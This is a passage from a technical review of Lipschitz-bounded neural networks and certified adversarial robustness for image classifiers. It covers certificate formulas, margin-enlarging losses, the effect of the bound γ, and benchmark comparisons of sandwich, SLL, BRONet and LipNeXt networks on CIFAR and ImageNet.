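In the worst case, a perturbation lowers the top score and raises a competing score by the same amount $a$. The score vector then moves a distance of $\sqrt2\,a$, while the gap between the two scores shrinks by $2a$. Bounding the two scores separately would give a factor of 2 instead of $\sqrt2$ and make the radius 29% smaller.

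With $\gamma = 1$ and a margin of 0.30, the radius is 0.212, or about 54/255. Papers on image classifiers usually state attack sizes in 255ths because image files store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual test sizes are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The certificate rules out every attack of size 36/255 on this image, but an attack of size 72/255 may exist.

These sizes are small. At 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by about two thirds of a level each.

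A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for all nearby images. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack of size $\varepsilon$. The share that would survive every possible attack of that size lies between the certified accuracy and the empirical accuracy, because some safe inputs have certificates that are too small, and some inputs that survive the attack tested would fail against a better one.

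The certificate can equal the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. If a two-class classifier decides by the sign of a single score, and that score has a Lipschitz bound of 1, the score's absolute value is a certificate because it cannot exceed the distance to the decision boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) considers the signed distance function, whose absolute value equals that distance, and shows that no classifier with the same accuracy has better certificates. For this function, one gradient step of the right length finds the nearest adversarial example. For other classifiers, the certificate is smaller than the true distance wherever the score grows more slowly than the bound allows.

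A single bound for all inputs need not certify fewer points than local bounds, even though a network may be much flatter around most images than at its steepest point. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved this for finite sets of points in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. If a classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify the points at radius $\varepsilon$, those with different predicted classes must lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A function that grows steadily with the distance from a boundary midway between the classes then certifies the same points with one global constant. Training may not find such a function, and the bound proven for a trained network may be larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant.

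### What other defences prove and cost

Adversarial training computes attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked images correctly. It gives no guarantee, because the search for the worst attack is approximate and a stronger attack may succeed later. It can also take a lot of computation. Brau and colleagues report that the best such network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, needed 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. Formal verification examines a finished network at one input, and a complete verifier either proves that no attack of size $\varepsilon$ exists or finds one. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so faster verifiers solve a relaxed version and sometimes give no answer. Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many copies of the input with Gaussian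 noise added and returns the most common prediction. It works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and usually takes several thousand runs per input, according to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024). An LBDN's certificate holds with certainty and takes one run of the network, but the designer must constrain the network from the start.

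Randomised smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz certification. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two leading classes have vote probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2) \right) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 80% and 20%, the radius is 0.21. Brau and colleagues explain the formula as a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound. Each transformed probability $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$ has the bound $1/\sigma$ as a function of the input, so the difference between two of them has the bound $2/\sigma$. The probabilities themselves have no closed formula, which is why the method needs so many samples.

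### Why a small bound is not enough

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes both the margin and the Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but the predictions and the radius stay the same. Dividing AlexNet's scores by 790,000, the product of its layers' norms, would give it a Lipschitz bound of 1 without changing its predictions, but it would also shrink a margin of 10 to about 0.00001.

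A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, around a CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph itself but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph.

The choice of $\gamma$ doesn't change which classifiers an LBDN can represent. Suppose the weights satisfy the semidefinite condition $H \succeq 0$ for some $\gamma$ and $\Lambda$. Dividing $H$ by $\gamma$ gives the matrix for a network with bound 1, multiplier $\Lambda/\gamma$ and last weight matrix $W_L/\gamma$. This matrix is still positive semidefinite because $\gamma > 0$, so the new network also satisfies the condition. If we also divide the output bias by $\gamma$, the new network has the same predictions and certified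 radii as the original.

The value of $\gamma$ affects the size of the scores that enter the loss function. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax and takes $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the true class $t$. With two classes, a correctly classified input with a certified radius of 0.2 has a loss of 0.56 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.057 at $\gamma = 10$. At $\gamma = 100$ the loss is less than a trillionth, and its gradient is too small to widen the margin much further. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, identified this as a weakness of cross-entropy, because the margin stops growing once the loss is small, even if the network could learn a larger one.

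Prach and Lampert showed that the choice of loss strongly affects both accuracy and certified accuracy. They trained one architecture, with a Lipschitz bound of 1, on CIFAR-10 with a loss that first divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant $\kappa$. When $\kappa = 0$, shrinking all the scores has no effect on the loss, so the loss does not favor wide margins. The network classified 93.2% of the test images correctly, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 0.0%. With $\kappa = 0.1$, small scores raise the loss, and the same architecture reached 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. No value of $\kappa$ gave good results on both measures.

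### Losses that enlarge the margin

A common remedy adds an offset $m$ and a temperature $T$ to cross-entropy:

$$\ell = -T \log p_t, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{f(x) - m\, e_t}{T} \right) ,$$

where $e_t$ has a 1 in the position of the true class and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting $m$ from the true class's score means that this class must win by more than $m$ before the loss becomes small. An offset of $\sqrt2\,\gamma\varepsilon$ corresponds to a certified radius of $\varepsilon$.

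In their certified robustness experiments, Wang and Manchester used $T = 0.25$ and an offset of $m = 3\sqrt2/2 \approx 2.12$, with $\gamma = 1$. This offset corresponds to a radius of 1.5, about ten times the size of the smallest attack tested, so training keeps widening margins that are already large enough to pass the test at that size.

To see how a loss treats easy and hard examples, let $M$ be the true class's score minus the highest other score, so that $M$ is negative for a misclassified example. With two classes, the loss falls at the rate

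$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(M-m)/T}}$$

as $M$ grows. For an example with $M = 0.30$, this rate is 0.43 with ordinary cross-entropy ($m = 0$, $T = 1$) and 0.999 with Wang and Manchester's settings. For an easy example with $M = 3$, it is below 0.05 in both cases. The offset thus makes training work as hard on narrowly correct examples as on misclassified ones, which helps certified accuracy but can reduce ordinary accuracy.

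As $T$ approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss $\max(0, m - M)$, which is zero for every example past the offset. At higher temperatures, these examples still have some influence. Brau and colleagues report that raising the temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy more.

Leino and colleagues made certification part of the classification task. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, written $\bot$, which means "not certified at radius $\varepsilon$". In the form that Brau and colleagues give, its score is

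$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x) + \sqrt2\, \gamma\, \varepsilon ,$$

where $c$ is the class with the highest ordinary score. The predicted class beats $\bot$ exactly when the margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,\gamma\varepsilon$, so any prediction other than $\bot$ comes with a certificate. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, and $\bot$ is never the right answer.

For a correctly classified example, $\bot$ is the strongest competitor, and adding it makes the loss fall faster as the true class's score rises. With two ordinary classes, $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 36/255$ and $M = 0.30$, the rate increases from 0.43 to 0.62. For an example misclassified by the same amount, the rate drops from 0.57 to 0.38, because the true class is then the runner-up and raising its score also raises the score of $\bot$. GloRo therefore puts more emphasis on narrowly correct examples and less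 on misclassified ones.

The original GloRo networks recompute $\gamma$ during training, as the product of the layers' spectral norms, instead of fixing it in advance. The loss falls if the margins grow or the bound shrinks. EMMA, a later version, adjusts the required gap to the closest competing class for each example.

Singla and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the certified radius, $\mu \max(0, M/\sqrt2)$, from the cross-entropy loss. This term rewards widening the margin at the same rate at every width, but has no effect on misclassified examples. Together with a new activation function, it raised certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 by 5.81 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.29. Lai and colleagues object that the term's gradient jumps when an example becomes correctly classified and can then dominate the cross-entropy gradient.

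Their BRONet, a network built from block reflector layers, uses a loss that has the opposite effect on easy examples. Logit annealing, named after the scores, which are also known as logits, multiplies the offset loss by a factor that vanishes as the true class's probability approaches 1:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{LA}} = -T\, (1 - p_t)^\beta \log p_t .$$

The probability $p_t$ includes the offset and temperature, as before. With two classes and $\beta = 1$, the losses fall at these rates as the margin grows:

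| Probability $p_t$ after the offset | Offset cross-entropy | Logit annealing, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Hard examples keep their full influence, while examples well past the offset lose nearly all of theirs.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with Singla and colleagues' extra term and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied more with the extra term (variance 0.100) than with logit annealing (0.080). On the much larger ImageNet, changing only the loss raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. But for the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 43.0% to 42.5%.

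Lai and colleagues justify their loss by arguing that Lipschitz-bounded networks have too little capacity to give every training example a wide margin. They support this with a theorem that sets a lower limit on the average margin loss when a network's complexity is low. They estimate complexity as the average length of an input multiplied by the Lipschitz bound and divided by a margin scale. But for CIFAR images, this estimate is well above 10 when the bound and the scale are both 1. Since the margin loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimate is too large for the theorem to give a useful limit.

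An experiment by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10 also contradicts the argument. They trained a fully connected network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 for 3,000 passes through the data, without the usual random changes to the images. Its certified accuracy was almost perfect on the training images, even at radius 1, but far lower on the test images. Capacity was therefore not the limit on CIFAR-10, although it may be on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

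### Scaling the input and the last layer

Many image classifiers first normalise their input by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change the differences between images, but the division enlarges them, which raises the Lipschitz bound of the whole pipeline by the same factor.

Wang and Manchester state that normalisation raised the bound in their CIFAR-10 experiments to about $4.1\gamma$, which corresponds to dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.24. For the image with a margin of 0.30 and $\gamma = 1$, the radius would fall from 54/255 to 13/255, and the certificate would no longer cover attacks of size 36/255. Leaving out the factor would make the claimed radius four times too large. Wang and Manchester removed the normalisation for their certified experiments.

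The last layer needs a different correction. In networks made of orthogonal layers, the final weight matrix has one row per class, and the rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Singla and colleagues argue that this makes learning harder when there are many classes, because turning one row towards a better direction forces the others to turn too. Their last-layer normalisation keeps each row at length 1 but lets it point in any direction.

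The final matrix can then have a spectral norm above 1, up to 10 for 100 classes, so the simple formula for the radius no longer applies. But the difference between two scores depends on only two rows, $w_c$ and $w_j$. If the layers before the last one have the bound $\gamma$, the certified radius is

$$r = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\gamma\, \|w_c - w_j\|} .$$

For perpendicular rows, the distance $\|w_c - w_j\|$ is $\sqrt2$, which gives the usual formula. For rows that point in opposite directions, it is 2, so using $\sqrt2$ would overstate the radius by 41%. For similar rows, it is close to zero, so even a small gap between the scores can give a large radius.

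The class that limits the radius need not be the runner-up. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the predicted class leads class A by 0.30 and class B by 0.36, with row distances of 1 and 1.8. The radius is 0.30 for class A and 0.20 for class B, so the certified radius is 0.20.

On CIFAR-100, last-layer normalisation raised the ordinary accuracy of a 15-layer orthogonal network by 4.80 percentage points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 4.71. Wang and Manchester used it for their certified experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

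The same idea can improve the certificate of an LBDN without last-layer normalisation. The output step of the sandwich form is $\sqrt\gamma\, B_L h_L + b_L$, so the difference between two scores has a Lipschitz bound of $\gamma$ times the distance between the corresponding rows of $B_L$. Since $\|B_L\| \le 1$, this bound is at most $\sqrt2\,\gamma$ and may be smaller.

### How the choice of γ affected training

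Wang and Manchester trained networks on CIFAR-10 with bounds of $\gamma = 1$, 10 and 100, and an ordinary convolutional network without a bound. They measured accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at the three usual sizes. With a suitable $\gamma$, every type of bounded network except AOL was more accurate than the ordinary one even on clean images. Too small a bound reduced clean accuracy. But under attacks of size 72/255 and 108/255, the smallest bound gave the best results for every type except AOL. At 72/255, the gain over the ordinary network was close to 60 percentage points.

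The scaling argument helps explain this pattern. For CIFAR-10, Wang and Manchester used the same loss as Trockman and Kolter, which is a hinge loss according to Brau and colleagues. With a fixed offset $m$, the hinge loss is zero once the certified radius reaches $m/(\sqrt2\,\gamma)$, so the radius needed at $\gamma = 100$ is only a hundredth of that needed at $\gamma = 1$. Training can then focus on classifying more images correctly.

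These results measure resistance to known attacks. With normalised inputs, the Lipschitz bound of the whole pipeline at $\gamma = 100$ is about 410, so certifying a prediction against perturbations of size 36/255 would require a margin of more than 80.

Wang and Manchester tried Lipschitz bounds from 0.5 to 16 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They chose 2 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for Tiny-ImageNet because these gave the best accuracy under attacks of size 36/255. The results may be slightly optimistic because the paper reports the same accuracy that was used to choose the bounds.

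The bound also changed how test error developed during training. The ordinary network's error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. With $\gamma = 100$ on CIFAR-10 and $\gamma = 10$ on CIFAR-100, the bounded networks' error fell steadily. The sandwich network got below the ordinary network's final error in less than half as many passes through the data.

These curves come from five runs and one ordinary architecture. All the networks used a learning rate that rises and then falls, so the temporary rise in error may be partly because ordinary networks are sensitive to large steps. The experiment shows that a bound can make training smoother, but not that it prevents double descent in general.

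### More training data

The loss and the bound determine how training trades accuracy for robustness, but the amount of data limits how well both carry over to new images. Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10, doubling the number of passes whenever they halved the data to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. More computation with the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

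They also constructed a problem in which robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or $-1$, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label, also 1 or $-1$, to every combination of them. One further coordinate contains the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can always be right by reading this coordinate, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change. A robust classifier must therefore learn the rule, and on combinations it has not seen it can do no better than guessing. Prach and Lampert prove that for any number of training examples there are problems of this kind on which every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

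CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left only 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on the remainder classified 85% of the test images correctly. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified accuracy of about 9%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even on its training images. Ordinary classifiers can thus use patterns that are too faint for a robust classifier to rely on.

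A gain of 5 points per doubling cannot continue indefinitely, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high, each doubling adds less. Generative models make it easy to enlarge the training set, but their images add less than 5 points per doubling. Lai and colleagues report that adding 4 million generated images to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10 raised the certified accuracy of LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network, from 69.8% to 78.1%. That is a gain of about 8 points from more than six doublings. On ImageNet, 2 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 37.6% to 40.7%. Prach and Lampert found that the benefit of generated images eventually diminishes if the network stays the same size, and suggest that the images' lower quality may also play a part.

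## Measured tightness, accuracy and robustness

A network with a loose Lipschitz bound is less sensitive to its input than the bound allows. Wang and Manchester measured this gap by training networks to reproduce a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1. Between −2 and 2, the wave falls at −1, rises at 0 and falls again at 1. The output of a network with Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ cannot jump, so it must cross each step on a ramp with slope at most $\gamma$ in magnitude.

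Each network had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters, and was trained on 300 random points. Wang and Manchester searched for the steepest slope by adjusting an input and a perturbation together with gradient ascent. The table gives the tightness, which is the steepest slope they found divided by $\gamma$.

| Bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1$ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
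| $\gamma = 5$ | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| $\gamma = 10$ | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

At $\gamma = 10$, the sandwich network reached a slope of 9.4, while the AOL network reached only 4.8. The search had only two numbers to adjust, so the low values probably come from flat networks rather than failed searches.

At $\gamma = 1$, the individual layers of the AOL, orthogonal and sandwich networks all had a tightness of at least 99.1%. The AOL and orthogonal networks lost tightness when their layers were combined, but the sandwich network did not. The spectral norms of its weight matrices had a product of 65.9, well above $\gamma$, so neighbouring layers were compensating for each other.

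The choice of activation explains part of the gap. Wang and Manchester used ReLU by default, and a ReLU network whose weight matrices have norm at most 1 cannot have slope 1 at one input and −1 at another. If it did, every first-layer unit with a non-zero weight would have to be on at both inputs, because a unit that is off would shrink the change passing through the layer. The input to each unit changes linearly with $x$, so these units would also be on everywhere in between. The layer's output would therefore move along a straight line, and the same argument would apply to each later layer. The whole network would then be linear between the two inputs, so its slope could not change sign.

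A sandwich network can have both slopes, as the two-unit network for $|x|$ shows. An orthogonal network can also have both if it uses MaxMin instead of ReLU. The experiment therefore compares the layers when they share an activation, rather than when each uses the activation that suits it best.

Training may also contribute at larger bounds. At $\gamma = 10$ the ideal ramp is only 0.1 wide, so on average it contains seven or eight of the 300 training points. Making the network steeper then reduces the loss very little.

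### Accuracy under attack

For image classification, Wang and Manchester built AOL, orthogonal and sandwich networks with nearly the same architecture of four convolutional and three dense layers. For SLL, they used its inventors' larger residual networks. Delattre and colleagues describe the small version as having 20 convolutional layers followed by seven dense ones.

On CIFAR-10, SLL was slightly more accurate than the sandwich network, but it had 41 million parameters, compared with 3 million for the sandwich network. The table shows selected results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, averaged over three runs. The attacks come from AutoAttack, and the last column gives the time for one pass through the training images on an Nvidia A5000 graphics card.

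| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack 36/255 | Attack 72/255 | Attack 108/255 | Parameters | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | |
| AOL large | 31.6% | 26.5% | 22.2% | 18.7% | 48M | 73 |
| Orthogonal small | 48.7% | 38.6% | 30.6% | 24.0% | 3M | 20 |
| Orthogonal medium | 51.1% | 41.4% | 33.0% | 26.4% | 12M | 22 |
| Orthogonal large | 52.2% | 42.5% | 34.3% | 27.4% | 48M | 55 |
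| SLL small | 52.9% | 41.9% | 32.9% | 25.5% | 41M | 29 |
| SLL large | 54.8% | 44.0% | 34.9% | 27.6% | 118M | 121 |
| Sandwich small | 54.2% | 44.3% | 35.5% | 28.4% | 3M | 19 |
| Sandwich medium | 56.5% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 12M | 23 |
| Sandwich large | 57.5% | 48.5% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 48M | 78 |
| **Tiny-ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| AOL small | 17.4% | 15.1% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 11M | 62 |
| Orthogonal medium | 30.9% | 26.0% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 43M | 89 |
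| SLL medium | 30.3% | 24.6% | 19.8% | 15.7% | 314M | 363 |
| Sandwich small | 34.7% | 29.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% | 10M | 60 |
| Sandwich medium | 35.0% | 29.9% | 25.3% | 21.4% | 37M | 139 |

On CIFAR-100, the medium sandwich network was more accurate than the large SLL network at every attack size, with about a tenth of the parameters and a fifth of the training time. On Tiny-ImageNet, the small sandwich network beat an SLL network with 31 times as many parameters. SLL networks are much deeper and have skip connections, so these results compare whole networks rather than layer types alone.

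Comparison with orthogonal networks better shows what the layer itself contributes. At equal size on CIFAR-100, switching from orthogonal to sandwich layers raised accuracy under the smallest attack by 5.7 to 6.0 percentage points, while making the orthogonal network 16 times larger raised it by only 3.9 points. The small and medium versions of both types trained at about the same speed, but the large sandwich network took 42% longer than the large orthogonal one.

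Part of this advantage may again come from ReLU. Orthogonal networks normally use MaxMin or a similar function, and Lai and colleagues note that MaxMin works better than ReLU in Lipschitz-bounded networks.

Wang and Manchester's AOL results are far below what the AOL layer can achieve. Lai and colleagues list a published AOL network with 136 million parameters that has a certified accuracy of 33.7% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation radius of 36/255. That is higher than the accuracy of Wang and Manchester's largest AOL network on unperturbed images.

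### Certified accuracy

Wang and Manchester used different networks to measure certified accuracy. They removed the input normalisation, added last-layer normalisation and set $\gamma$ to 1, whereas the CIFAR-100 networks in the attack experiment had $\gamma = 2$. The certified networks also had more convolutional layers, with six for CIFAR-100 and eight for Tiny-ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100 at 36/255, the medium sandwich network kept 47.1% accuracy under attack, while the certified network had a certified accuracy of 35.3%. The gap reflects both the changes to the network and any looseness in the certificates. Even for a single network, the share of images that are truly safe can lie anywhere between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

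Lai and colleagues measured certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on the same networks, using the medium version of BRONet, which they built from block reflector layers. On CIFAR-100, 40.0% of the test images were certified at 36/255 and 47.3% survived AutoAttack. At 108/255, the figures were 19.4% and 35.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, they were 40.4% and 62.6%, so more than a fifth of the images survived the attack without being certified, and it is unknown whether their predictions were safe.

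The next table compares certified accuracies. It also includes LiResNet, a residual network whose layer norms are estimated during training and penalised when large, and LipNeXt, whose orthogonal matrices are trained directly. None of the networks were trained on generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified 36/255 | Certified 72/255 | Certified 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
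| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| SLL small | 41M | 44.9% | 34.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| SLL extra large | 236M | 46.5% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 22.7% |
| Sandwich | 26M | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| **Tiny-ImageNet** | | | | | |
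| SLL small | 167M | 26.6% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| SLL extra large | 1.1B | 32.1% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| Sandwich | 39M | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| LiResNet | 133M | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the sandwich network beat an SLL network 28 times its size on every measure. On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network, with nine times as many parameters as the sandwich network, beat it on every measure. Even the small SLL network certified slightly more images than the sandwich network at the two larger attack sizes. Wang and Manchester copied the SLL results from the original SLL paper, whose authors later corrected their code. Lai and colleagues list slightly different figures for the largest SLL network, such as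 36.7% instead of 36.5% on CIFAR-100 at 36/255, but the ranking stays the same.

The sandwich network's lead over orthogonal layers is also smaller in certified accuracy than in accuracy under attack. Lai and colleagues list two published orthogonal networks for CIFAR-100, SOC with 27 million parameters and LOT with 18 million. At 36/255, their certified accuracies are 34.8% and 35.2%, almost the same as the sandwich network's 35.3%. At 108/255, the sandwich network is clearly ahead, with 20.3% against 15.8% and 16.2%. The orthogonal networks come from a family that uses MaxMin or a similar activation, and their architecture and loss also differ from the sandwich network's.

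### BRONet and LipNeXt

By 2026 the sandwich network no longer had the best results. On CIFAR-100 at a perturbation radius of 36/255, BRONet certified about 5 percentage points more images than the sandwich network, and the larger LipNeXt about 9 points more.

The newer networks have a smaller advantage against large attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet has a higher certified accuracy than the sandwich network at 36/255 (29.0% against 24.7%), but a lower one at 108/255 (12.1% against 13.4%). At 108/255, the sandwich network certifies 40% of the images it classifies correctly, and BRONet certifies 29%. This difference may not come from the layers, because the loss function can also trade accuracy for larger certified radii. Similarly, Hu and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, 49.0%, although its clean accuracy is about 10 points lower than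 LipNeXt's.

For these comparisons, Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues reused the 2023 results for sandwich networks instead of training new ones. Those results came from smaller networks and probably much shorter training. BRONet was trained for 800 passes through the CIFAR images, while Wang and Manchester used 100 in their attack experiments.

Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, the large sandwich network from 2023 and the medium BRONet have similar accuracy. The sandwich network reaches 48.5% against BRONet's 47.3% at a perturbation size of 36/255, but 32.9% against 35.5% at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet leads at all three perturbation sizes, with 36.3% against 29.9% at the smallest. The training recipes differ too much to rank the layers from these results.

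LipNeXt's main advantage is that it can be scaled up. Hu and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table compares it with earlier networks at a perturbation radius of 36/255. Training times are for one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per pass | Clean accuracy | Certified 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
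| LiResNet | 51M | no | 5.3 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 10.5 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | not reported | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 8.9 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 17.8 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The LipNeXt network with a billion parameters trained faster than BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many. LipNeXt avoids Fourier transforms and runs in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas BRONet's convolutions need complex numbers at higher precision. Convolutional sandwich layers also use Fourier transforms, so they would probably be hard to scale up for the same reason.

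The gain in certified accuracy is modest for such large networks. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters and no generated training images, is only half a percentage point ahead of a BRONet trained with generated images. The difference is greater for large attacks. At radius 1, about seven times the smallest radius tested, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 22.4% and LiResNet's was 14.2%. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

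Further experiments varied depth and width on a 400-class subset of ImageNet. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. With 2,048 channels, increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers gave only 26.8%. Among networks with a billion parameters, those with 32 layers worked best.

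Hu and colleagues also tested changes to one part of LipNeXt at a time. Removing the spatial shift lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network could no longer combine neighbouring pixels. Shifting all the channels instead of a quarter of them gave 67.4%. Accuracy changed little when they replaced the activation with MaxMin (72.7%) or left out the step that restores exact orthogonality after each pass (72.3%).

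### Layer, loss, size and data

Published results can differ for many reasons besides the layer. To isolate its effect, Lai and colleagues put seven types of convolution into the LiResNet architecture and trained each model with the logit annealing loss and generated images. Because of memory limits, they used fewer layers for LOT, Cayley and Cholesky, three ways of making weight matrices orthogonal. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at 36/255.

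| Convolution | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59M | 85.7% / 76.4% | 59.4% / 47.6% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 85.4% / 76.6% | 59.4% / 47.4% |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 85.6% / 76.8% | 59.4% / 47.6% |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 86.7% / 77.7% | 61.1% / 48.7% |
| Penalised norms (LiResNet) | 12 | 83M | 86.7% / 78.1% | 61.1% / 48.9% |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 86.6% / 78.2% | 60.9% / 48.9% |
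| Block reflector | 12 | 68M | 87.2% / 78.3% | 61.6% / 49.1% |

The best and worst certified accuracies on each dataset differ by less than 2 percentage points. An earlier Cayley network, whose result Lai and colleagues quote, had a certified accuracy of 61.4% on CIFAR-10. The new architecture, loss and data together raised the result for Cayley layers by about 16 points, while replacing the Cayley layers with block reflector layers added only 0.6 points.

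The comparison doesn't include the sandwich layer. A sandwich layer with ReLU can represent functions that networks with norm-1 weights and ReLU cannot, so its effect could be larger than the differences in the table. But networks of sandwich layers might have to use fewer layers, as the networks with Cayley convolutions did, because both kinds of layer compute a matrix inverse at every frequency.

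Several experiments changed mainly one factor. These are their certified accuracies on CIFAR-100 at 36/255:

| Factor | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | SOC to block reflector, in a ten-layer orthogonal network | 35.5% | 36.7% |
| Layer | AOL scaling to a tighter scaling, in a small SLL network | 35.1% | 35.5% |
| Loss | Cross-entropy to logit annealing, in a ten-layer orthogonal network | 34.1% | 35.4% |
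| Size | BRONet, from 37M to 68M parameters | 40.1% | 40.2% |
| Size | LipNeXt, from 64M to 256M parameters | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| Data | BRONet, with 1 million generated images | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| Data | LipNeXt with 256M parameters, with generated images | 44.1% | 51.2% |

The tighter scaling in the second row comes from Delattre and colleagues, who kept SLL's architecture, loss and optimiser unchanged. The new scaling raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than 1 point for both SLL networks on both datasets.

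Generated images had by far the largest effect in these tests, and they also changed how much a larger network helped. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7% and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 54.9% to 55.8%.

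On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their changes to LiResNet one at a time. The new loss raised certified accuracy at 36/255 to 36.6%, then a length-preserving pooling step raised it to 37.1%, and block reflector layers raised it to 37.6%. The block reflector layers thus accounted for 0.5 of the 2.3 points gained, although a different order might divide the gain differently.

These results make it hard to judge how the sandwich layer compares with newer designs. The differences in results between the 2023 sandwich network and BRONet or LipNeXt are no larger than the effect of training data alone, and the networks also differ in size, loss and training time.

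### Tests on tabular data

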